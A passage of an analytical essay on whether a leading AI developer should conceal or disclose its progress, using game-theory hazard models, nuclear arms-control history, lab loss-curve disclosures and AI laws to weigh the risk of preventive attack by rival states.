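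The watching state attacks sooner when the coming shift in power is larger or when war would do it less harm, and usually also when the programme is easier to complete. In the simulations, it often attacks so much sooner that a faster programme is less likely to succeed than a slower one. A laboratory that hurries to get through the dangerous period before anyone reacts may therefore lead its rival to attack sooner, provided the rival knows how fast such work can go.

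Better intelligence has mixed effects. It makes mistaken attacks rarer, and it usually makes the rival more willing to wait, because news may arrive that settles the question. It also catches more programmes that really are close to success. In the simplest case, the rival never attacks on suspicion and always attacks on proof that the programme has reached the second stage. The probability that the programme succeeds is then

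b / (b + m − bm),

where m is the yearly chance that the rival learns which stage the programme is in. If b is 25% and m is 30%, the programme succeeds 53% of the time and suffers an attack 47% of the time. If concealment cuts m to 10%, the risk of attack falls to 23%.

Concealment is much less useful against a rival that also attacks after a long silence. Cutting m then makes the rival more likely to run out of patience and attack a programme that is still in its first stage. It also makes it harder for a slow programme to benefit from its rival knowing how little progress it has made. Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can sometimes encourage proliferation, because a state that learns a programme has barely advanced will leave it alone for longer. Being watched would likewise benefit a laboratory that is further behind than its rivals fear.

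Some evidence suggests that governments time their attacks by how close a rival seems to success. In the peacetime data summarised in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, preventive attacks occurred in about 6% of cases where success seemed less than four years away, compared with 1.9% when it seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near.

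But two of the best-known attacks don't fit the pattern. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Bas and Coe assume that nobody thought either country was close to a bomb, since neither had finished its reactor. Israel seems to have worried about losing the chance to attack easily, which can happen long before a weapon is ready. Also, most of the intelligence estimates in the data are American, even where another state was considering an attack.

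### When doubt deters

A state can also deter an attack by hiding what it has. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may have advanced weapons and can refuse inspections, and a big power that must decide whether to attack it. The big power may be a dove, which never attacks, a hawk, which always does, or an opportunist, which would attack an unarmed state but would normally leave an armed one alone. Only the opportunist needs to know what the small power has.

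Suppose an opportunist gains two units by attacking an unarmed state and loses four by attacking an armed one. It does not attack if it thinks the chance that the state is armed is above one third. An unarmed state can therefore be safe as long as its enemy is unsure enough about whether it has weapons, an effect known as "deterrence by doubt".

Baliga and Sjöström challenge the usual view that inspections promote peace. They focus on cases where a small power would always try to arm itself if it had to reveal that it was unarmed. If its enemies can't tell whether it is armed, it has less need to arm. When weapons are expensive enough, this ambiguity reduces their spread so much that even the big power prefers not to know whether the small power has them. The small power may still be worse off, because some opportunists will risk attacking it when it is armed, and proof of its weapons would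 have deterred them.

In this model, an armed state can put itself in danger by supplying that proof. The big power fears that a few leaders would share advanced weapons with terrorists, and it may take the announcement as a sign that it is facing one of them. A country that announced an AI breakthrough could have the same problem if its rival thought that only a government bent on domination would publicize one.

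The rival that worries an AI leader usually resembles what Baliga and Sjöström call a "tough dove", which would attack an armed state but has no wish to attack an unarmed one, rather than an opportunist. More doubt about whether a state is armed makes an opportunist less likely to attack and a tough dove more likely to. The opportunist in the example above holds back if it puts the chance of a hidden capability above one third, while the frightened rival in the earlier example holds back if it puts that chance below two thirds. A state facing both would want their estimates to stay between one third and two thirds.

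*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* analyses a nation with two possible enemies, one that would attack if it saw weakness and another that would attack if it saw growing strength. Whether it makes sense for the nation to stay ambiguous about its capacity depends on how hawkish the two enemies are and how accurate their intelligence is. Accuracy matters because the nation cannot fully control what its enemies believe, since they also draw on what their own spies find.

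Deterrence by doubt also requires a capability that could hurt an attacker now. A hidden AI system that was already very good at cyberattacks might deter an attack. One that might help design new weapons in two years would not, although it could still alarm a rival that was thinking about the balance of power by then. A secret AI project may therefore provoke rivals for much of its development without deterring them.

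### What RAND's models of the AGI race assume

RAND has published game-theory papers about the AGI race, but they concentrate on choices other than whether to hide progress. In the basic game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by giving less attention to risk. They choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. Both have the same information, so they agree on how valuable it is to be first and how dangerous it is to hurry.

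These assumptions keep the model simple, but they also prevent it from showing how concealment affects the risk of attack. In the model, neither country can have a secret lead, misjudge the other's strength, or attack. The paper does suggest one drawback of secrecy. It concludes that countries will have reason to keep accelerating until they can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. That common knowledge would be harder to establish if each side hid what its systems could do.

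*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes attacks in its model of competition between the United States and China. It starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes competition more intense and less stable. In a final version, growing existential risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

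In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both players know the payoffs, and each has one choice that is best whatever the other does. If that choice is sabotage, a country will sabotage its rival without first finding out how advanced the rival's AI is. Hiding progress could make the target harder to reach, but it wouldn't remove the motive. It can change the country's decision only if that decision depends on what the country believes about its rival's AI.

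### Comparing an open project with a hidden one

The arguments so far can be combined in a simple comparison of hazards. It is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. It uses four quantities, the first three of them monthly rates:

- λ is the hazard of a preventive attack on a project that makes its progress in the open;
- σ is the hazard of an attack on suspicion alone while a project is hidden;
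- δ is the detection rate, the chance that the rival discovers what the project has achieved;
- q is the chance that the rival attacks when it makes that discovery.

If the rival discovers the project and does not attack, the project is now visible and its hazard returns to λ. While the project remains hidden, the rival may attack on suspicion, or discover the truth and attack because of it, so the total hazard is σ + δq. Hiding therefore helps exactly when

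σ + δq < λ.

In the earlier illustration, an open project faces a 0.4% risk of attack each month. If a hidden project faces a 0.1% monthly risk from suspicion alone, and the rival would attack 10% of the time on discovering it, then hiding lowers the risk as long as the chance of discovery is below 3% a month. A 3% monthly chance amounts to slightly more than an even chance of discovery over two years.

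The probability that a hidden project avoids an attack up to time T is

exp(−λT) + (λ − σ − δq) × [exp(−λT) − exp(−(σ + δ)T)] / (σ + δ − λ).

The first term is what an open project would achieve, and the rest is the gain or loss from hiding. The ratio at the end is always positive, so whether hiding helps or hurts depends only on the sign of λ − σ − δq. While the rates stay constant, the length of the period changes the size of this effect but not its direction.

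Over 24 months, the open project has a 9.2% chance of being attacked. Hiding progress cuts this to 5.1% if the detection rate is 1% a month, but raises it to 11.8% if the rate is 5% a month. The table varies the other assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even detection rate a month | Risk over 24 months if open | If hidden, with 1% detection | If hidden, with 5% detection |
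|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 11.8% |
| Chance of attack on discovery is 30% | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 24.8% |
| Suspicion hazard is 0.3% | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Suspicion hazard is 0.4% | None | 9.2% | 11.1% | 15.5% |
| Open hazard is 0.2% | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| Open hazard is 1% | 9% | 21.3% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

### What changes the result

The detection rate the leader can tolerate depends heavily on how the rival would react to a discovery. If a larger hidden gap raises q from 10% to 30%, the leader can tolerate a detection rate of only 1% a month, or about a one-in-five chance of discovery over two years. A rival might react more strongly to a large gap because it would have less time to catch up, and because it might wonder why the leader had hidden so much.

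When suspicion is high enough that σ reaches λ, hiding never helps, even if security is so good that the rival has no chance of discovering anything. A laboratory that went silent after years of openness could easily reach that point, since the silence calculation showed that silence is most alarming in that case.

The table probably overstates the advantage of hiding a project that would be in great danger if it were open. Concealment looks best in that case because it avoids a larger hazard, but a rival frightened enough to attack a visible project at a rate of 1% a month would probably also be quicker to attack on suspicion and more likely to attack on discovery. If all three quantities rose in proportion, with σ at 0.25% and q at 25%, the break-even detection rate would still be 3%.

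The comparison also favors concealment by assuming that the hazard returns to λ after a discovery. A rival that catches the leader hiding one breakthrough may suspect it of hiding others. If the hazard doubled after discovery, a project with a 3% detection rate would face a risk of 11.4% over two years instead of 9.2%.

The chance of attack on discovery, q, will probably rise as the hidden gap grows. Suppose q starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each month, with a detection rate of 3%. The hidden project is safer than an open one for the first ten months and less safe after that. A leader might plan to hide for ten months and then announce everything.

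The flaw in that plan is that an announcement would reveal the same gap as a discovery. If it carried the same 10% chance of an attack, the leader would do better to stay hidden, because hiding for the remaining 14 months adds only about two percentage points to the risk that an open project would face. Announcing is better only if the rival is much calmer about a gap the leader reveals than about one it discovers. This may be true, but relying on it would be a considerable risk. A leader who was sensible to hide progress at the start can therefore keep hiding it after that has stopped being safe, because announcing looks worse.

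The leader can lower δ with better security, though a visible effort to harden the project could raise σ. Dispersing the work across many sites might lower q by making an attack less likely to succeed. Neither measure reveals anything about the leader's aims, so the rival's fear of those aims would still affect all the other terms.

### Putting the risk into a forecast

A forecast of AI progress could include preventive action by simulating both what the leading laboratory can do and what its rival believes it can do. The risk of attack in the simulation should depend on the rival's belief. In an open project, that belief follows the laboratory's true capability after a short delay. If the project is hidden, capability can climb steeply while the rival's estimate, and with it the risk of attack, barely changes.

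Each simulated month would then have three steps. First, the forecaster updates the laboratory's capability, and then the rival's estimate of it, using whatever the rival could have seen or inferred from silence. Second, the forecaster uses that estimate to set the chance that the rival attacks on suspicion. Third, with probability δ, the rival discovers the truth. Its estimate then jumps to the real level, and it attacks immediately with probability q, which should be higher when the jump is larger. The corrected forecast is the share of many simulated histories that reach a milestone without an attack.

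A smooth hazard curve would not show these jumps. Two projects could have the same total risk over two years, but one could face it evenly while the other faced almost all of it in the week after an employee defected. Even an open project would have small jumps, because rivals learn most on the days when a company releases a model or publishes results.

In the earlier illustration, the threat of an attack cut an open project's chance of reaching a milestone within two years from 50% to 45%. A hidden project's chance would be 47% with a 1% detection rate and 44% with a 5% rate. Forecasters disagree about the speed of AI progress by much more than this. With hazards of this size, whether the leader hides affects the risk of war far more than it affects the date of the milestone.

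The difference is larger if attacks occur mostly in the fastest scenarios. Suppose the detection rate is 5%, and q is 30% in the half of scenarios where the laboratory would reach the milestone and 10% in the others. The fast scenarios then face a 24.8% risk of attack, which reduces the chance of reaching the milestone to 38%. A forecaster who applied the average risk to every scenario would estimate 41%.

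Forecasters outside the laboratory face some of the same difficulties as the rival. If they estimate progress from public models, they will underestimate both the true capability and how large a jump the rival will see when it finds out. They may then predict technical progress that is too slow and be too confident that nobody will interrupt the work.

### Which numbers have evidence behind them

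Any value of λ for AI projects is a guess, but the nuclear record gives some guidance. If each case in Bas and Coe's data is one year of one programme, attack rates of 6% and 1.9% a year are about 0.5% and 0.16% a month. The illustrative 0.4% lies between them. But few of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, so these figures are probably too high for an open strike between the United States and China, and they could be too low for covert sabotage.

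There is more evidence about the detection rate, but the rate varies enormously between cases. Outsiders took roughly 17 years to learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, a rate of about 0.5% a month. Soviet spies found out about the American atomic bomb project almost as soon as it began. An AI project's capability is much harder to see than its scale, and plausible rates for detecting it lie on both sides of the 3% break-even rate.

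Historical cases show that q depends heavily on who makes the discovery. Israel attacked the Syrian reactor in 2007 after the United States had refused to, and the United States did not attack when it detected the first Soviet atomic test. Bas and Coe found that attacks were about three times as common when success seemed near. That gives some reason to let q rise as a project advances, but it doesn't establish the 10% or the 30% figure.

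Nobody has measured σ, and it may be impossible to measure. Governments rarely go to war over suspicion, and when they do, they usually have other motives too, as the United States did in Iraq. Wars that suspicion nearly caused leave even less evidence. A leading state deciding whether to hide its progress could ask its intelligence services what the rival knows, and might get a useful answer. It would learn less by asking how the rival would react to a long silence, because the rival's own officials may not know until it happens.

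## What can be disclosed without provoking rivals or helping them?

A leader in AI that doesn't know how a rival will react to silence may prefer to disclose something. The disclosure has to calm the rival without showing it what to attack or how to catch up. Arms control negotiators have struggled with this problem for about a century. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

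### Why inspection can be dangerous

In their model, monitoring under an agreement must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, there is no agreement.

The first requirement can be written as a simple condition. Let τ be the chance that monitoring catches a secret attempt to arm in a given period, λ the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k its cost. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if it were caught. S is what the two sides together gain from the agreement, which is the most that the cheat could lose. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay when

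[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Suppose that S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 38% of attempts. If the chance is 30%, it must catch at least 71%. Suppose also that inspectors good enough to catch 60% of attempts would learn enough about the state's bases to make an attack tempting. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 20%, but not when it is 30%. A secret AI project that could succeed quickly would therefore need very close inspection, which a government is least likely to accept.

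In this model, only inspectors' accidental discoveries can prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach one, however tempting it was to cheat.

A rival can badly misread resistance to inspection, as the United States did with Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away might likewise be protecting trade secrets or its defences against sabotage.

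A state may also refuse inspection to hide that it is weak. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how little equipment it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer that had exaggerated its progress would have the same reason to keep inspectors out, even if the truth would reassure its rivals.

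### What the superpowers let each other see

In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" proposal as a form of spying. The Soviet Union would have revealed more than the United States, because much about American forces was already public, while Soviet secrecy hid how few long-range bombers the country had. Photographs might have calmed American fears of falling behind in bombers, but they would also have helped the US Air Force identify targets.

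By the time of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which produced agreements in 1972, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The two governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal their forces from them. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making these agreements possible after similar talks had failed in 1964. The naval treaties of the 1920s had also worked because nobody could build a battleship without foreign spies noticing.

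Satellites can find large data centres, so two governments could agree not to disguise AI sites above a certain size. This would make a huge secret project harder to build, but it wouldn't show how good anyone's models were.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspectors because it banned missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

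Negotiators solved the problem by limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States proposed continuous access to only one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought this risk acceptable. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

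### Why AI is harder to inspect

The INF sensor worked because a banned missile had a recognisable size and shape, but a military AI model may be identical to a commercial one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Vaynman and Volpe's later chapter for Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and the technology runs through much of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors must therefore look closely to identify military uses, and because the technology is so widespread, they will also see a great deal that is unrelated to the inspection.

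This is why they reject the popular idea of an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. States accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a power station reveals little about a country's armed forces. To check what an AI model was for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, its training data and its owner's plans for it.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might have to mark military systems with a digital signature, run them on separate hardware and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. Outsiders would have to follow the same rules to buy advanced military AI from members. Companies might join for access to government contracts, or because they feared being excluded from important markets. The American chemical industry accepted the treaty banning chemical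 weapons partly because it could have lost up to $600 million a year if it were shut out of regulated markets.

They say their plan requires that nobody can keep a secret lead for long and that cheating brings only a small advantage. A laboratory using a hidden model to build better ones could violate both conditions. Even a successful cartel would mostly reveal which weapons contained AI, so a government worried about an unreleased model at a commercial laboratory would learn little from it.

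### Disclosing a few chosen facts

A developer could disclose much less than an inspector would see. Structured transparency means revealing chosen indicators, such as test results or the amount of computing power used, while keeping model weights and methods secret. The main options differ in what they reveal and to whom.

| Disclosure | What it shows | Whom it could reassure | What it gives away |
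|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores for internal models | The level of AI progress and, if regular, its speed | A rival that overestimates the developer | How far competitors have to go |
| Computing-power reports | The scale of a project | A rival that fears a large hidden project | The size of a target, and perhaps its location |
| Outside evaluators | A conclusion drawn from confidential evidence | Anyone who trusts the evaluator | Little, unless the evaluator leaks |
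| Reports to the developer's own government | Whatever the law requires | That government | Nothing directly, though more people hold the secret |
| Direct talks between governments | Facts and intentions that each side chooses to share | The rival government | Whatever the negotiators choose to reveal |

A capability score reassures a rival only if the rival had feared something worse. In the earlier example, new evidence could prevent an attack or cause one, depending on whether it made the rival think a breakthrough was less likely or more likely. So a leader that has made a breakthrough can't calm its rival just by publishing accurate scores.

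In his essay for AI Futures against training AGI in secret, Kokotajlo suggests that companies promise to publish their best internal scores once their models pass an agreed level. Every foreign government would then learn from the first publication that a company had passed that level. Regular reporting that began earlier would be less dramatic. It would also make any later gap in the reports very suspicious, so a company would find it hard to stop.

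Kokotajlo would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models a company uses internally, and have companies publish their arguments that these models are safe. The access would expose the models to far more scrutiny than a list of scores would, but it would also give away more, because some researchers might be working for a rival and others could have their accounts hacked. Scores and safety arguments would be much less useful to someone trying to copy a model.

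Reports of computing power are hard to design because the total doesn't show what a company used it for. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to separate work that makes AI more capable from safety research and ordinary products. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to escape it, and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A foreign government reading a report of computing power would want an equally strict definition.

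Outside evaluators are the closest equivalent to the INF sensor. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could see everything and report only whether a state was complying, provided both sides trusted it. METR did something similar in autumn 2026 when it read Anthropic's confidential data and published its conclusion about the speed of progress, although Anthropic removed much of the evidence. But METR is American and depended on Anthropic for access, so Chinese officials would have little reason to believe its report that an American laboratory had made no breakthrough.

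### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 the two leading American companies tried voluntary disclosure of a single number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower number means better prediction. He proposed that laboratories use perplexity and other measurements to set common limits. No laboratory would pass a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

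According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. OpenAI expected more transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and its record showed losses falling much faster in 2026.

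Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo welcoming the disclosure and adding, "More than Anthropic did!" OpenAI's post quickly led Anthropic, its closest competitor, to disclose something too. Twelve days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind".

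The figures are less informative than they appear. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objected that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which rewards it for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples from his post, using Anthropic's capability score, the AECI.

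| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A company could publish its models' loss honestly and still hide most of a breakthrough in reinforcement learning. An intelligence service that judged GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss alone would have thought GPT-4.5 was the strongest, although o3 was well ahead of it. It would also have seen no difference between GPT-4o and o1, although they were further apart in capability than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

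Kaplan also objected that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains or tests a model, and that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A worried rival would learn more from the last of these than from loss, since it bears directly on how fast the gap will grow.

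Nobody outside the companies can yet check these numbers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that a later essay by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, named no outside verifier or government overseer. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, at a real cost. A foreign government would have to take their word for this. Kaplan's post does raise the possibility of evaluators working inside the laboratories.

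A published threshold could also attract an attack. RAND's researchers doubted that a rival would know when to sabotage a bid for superintelligence, because progress has no obvious threshold. OpenAI has named a range of loss in which it expects transformative capabilities. If the proposed limits worked, a rival could see from the loss that the company had stopped short of that range. If they didn't, a rival could see the loss falling toward the range and conclude that it was running out of time to attack.

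### Does disclosure speed up rivals?

A rival that learns how far ahead the leader is may work faster or take more risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model the risk-taking in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and each decides how careful to be. The winner is the team with the highest capability after subtracting what it gives up for safety, and the less careful the winner was, the more likely a disaster. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own capabilities and one another's.

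A two-team version of the model shows why. Each team gains nothing if the other wins. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and each team chooses a level of caution from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full caution and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 42%.

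With full information, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A lead of 0.1 allows caution of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows full caution. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when the race is close. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, also finds that the effect of information depends on the conditions of the race.

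In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, disasters come from carelessness, and teams cannot attack each other. The same disclosure could make a preventive attack less likely and an accident more likely. Teams in the model also don't assume the worst when they lack information about their rivals. A government that hears nothing and concludes that it is losing may neglect safety as much as one that knows its rivals' capabilities.

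Disclosure can also help a rival directly, by showing that something is possible. In 1939, the French estimate of the number of neutrons released by fission prompted governments to start research. AI companies already show what is possible whenever they publicise a new result, but a rival gains more from the model itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, selling access to a strong model helps China much more than publishing the score of an unreleased one.

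If Kokotajlo is right that China's spies will find out most of what companies would disclose, disclosure would do little to help or reassure China. It would mainly benefit the public, outside scientists and legislators, because they have no spies to get the information for them.

### What the law requires

Current laws require little public disclosure about models that a company uses only internally. The most specific is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. The law covers danger rather than capability, so a company that judged a powerful model to be safe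 might have little to report about how capable it was.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of the 15 days California generally allows.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this threshold. The accompanying voluntary code of practice asks signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and report to the Commission by the time they release it. Lawyers disagree about how far the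 Act and the code cover a model that never leaves the company.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the three main proposals that Congress is considering. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, but that rule alone would not cover models the company kept internal. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most to keep the government informed about internal models, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

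These laws could help officials give a rival an accurate account of what their own country's companies have built, though none is meant to reassure a foreign government. But each new office that receives confidential reports gives foreign spies another target.

### Protection against reassurance

Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that it has no need to attack. Protection includes hiding facilities, hardening them and building spares. Its costs come early and can be high. Threats may be cheaper, but they work badly against sabotage that the victim can't trace. Reassurance could include transparency, shared technology, or deliberately leaving data centres open to attack so that the rival knows it could respond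 to a betrayal.

These strategies can undermine one another. Hiding and hardening data centres removes the vulnerability that might have reassured a rival, and sharing technology may make the rival better at attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures that do little harm to the other strategies, such as spare capacity and a better ability to trace attacks. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy based on such resilience, aimed at surviving the arrival of AGI whoever develops it first.

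Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to be more transparent. He also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI system. These aims are partly compatible, because a government could hide where its models run and still disclose what they can do. But China could not check a declared total of computing power if some data centres were hidden. Dispersing the work across publicly known sites would give some of the same protection and damage trust less.

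### Why knowing capabilities is not enough

Even if a rival knew exactly what the leader's models could do, it would still have to guess how the leader would use them. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They give two reasons why good behaviour now is weak evidence of future restraint.

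The first is the "power shift problem". A country may behave well today because others can restrain it, and behave differently once they can't. A promise is credible only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it. The prospect of a damaged reputation may be enough to make a country keep an ordinary promise, but that damage could seem trivial beside a decisive strategic advantage. An aggressive government could also make reassuring promises that it planned to break once it was strong enough.

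The second problem is the "type shift problem". A new president may want different things, and the same president may want more once it becomes possible to get more. Even a rival that knew exactly what the present government wants could not be sure about the next one. Better information about capabilities solves neither problem. Proof of a very powerful model may make both worse by showing that the government will soon be tempted to seek more.

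Patell and Guest don't think reassurance is hopeless, because a real rival would also be unsure whether such an advantage was possible or would last. The earlier example shows how much a modest change could matter. A rival that is certain of the leader's breakthrough expects to keep 20% of what is at stake, and an attack is worth 30% to it. Suppose that it would keep 45% if the leader showed restraint. If p is the chance it gives to restraint, waiting is worth

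0.2 + 0.25p,

which is more than 30% when p is above 40%. The rival can think the leader more likely than not to betray it and still prefer to wait.

The paper distinguishes promises that would be damaging to break from what it calls foreclosure guarantees, which would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. Its more immediate suggestions include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, and changing who in government can use the most powerful systems. The stronger guarantees would depend partly on technology that doesn't exist yet.

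Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, they may read an American company's safety pledge as government policy. Or they may ignore it, because the government could take over the company's models and only the government can make credible promises about its own actions.

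### Talks between the United States and China

In May 2026, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold further talks on AI, but the agreement did not commit either country to disclose test results, admit inspectors or warn the other before a major advance. Officials from the two countries had first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that meeting achieved little and did not lead to a regular series. That November, though, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

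A working channel would let each government explain actions that the other might misread. American officials could tell Beijing, for example, that a laboratory had stopped publishing because of a failed training run or a safety review. Bohr proposed this kind of private disclosure in 1944, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb project before a bomb was ready.

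Such a message would be easy to fake, so China would need a way to check it. If Chinese intelligence can see as much of the American laboratories as many experts fear, it may already be able to compare what American officials say in private with what its spies report. The United States would gain credibility each time it told the truth and the two accounts matched. If it lied, it would risk losing that credibility when it most needed China to believe that no breakthrough had happened.
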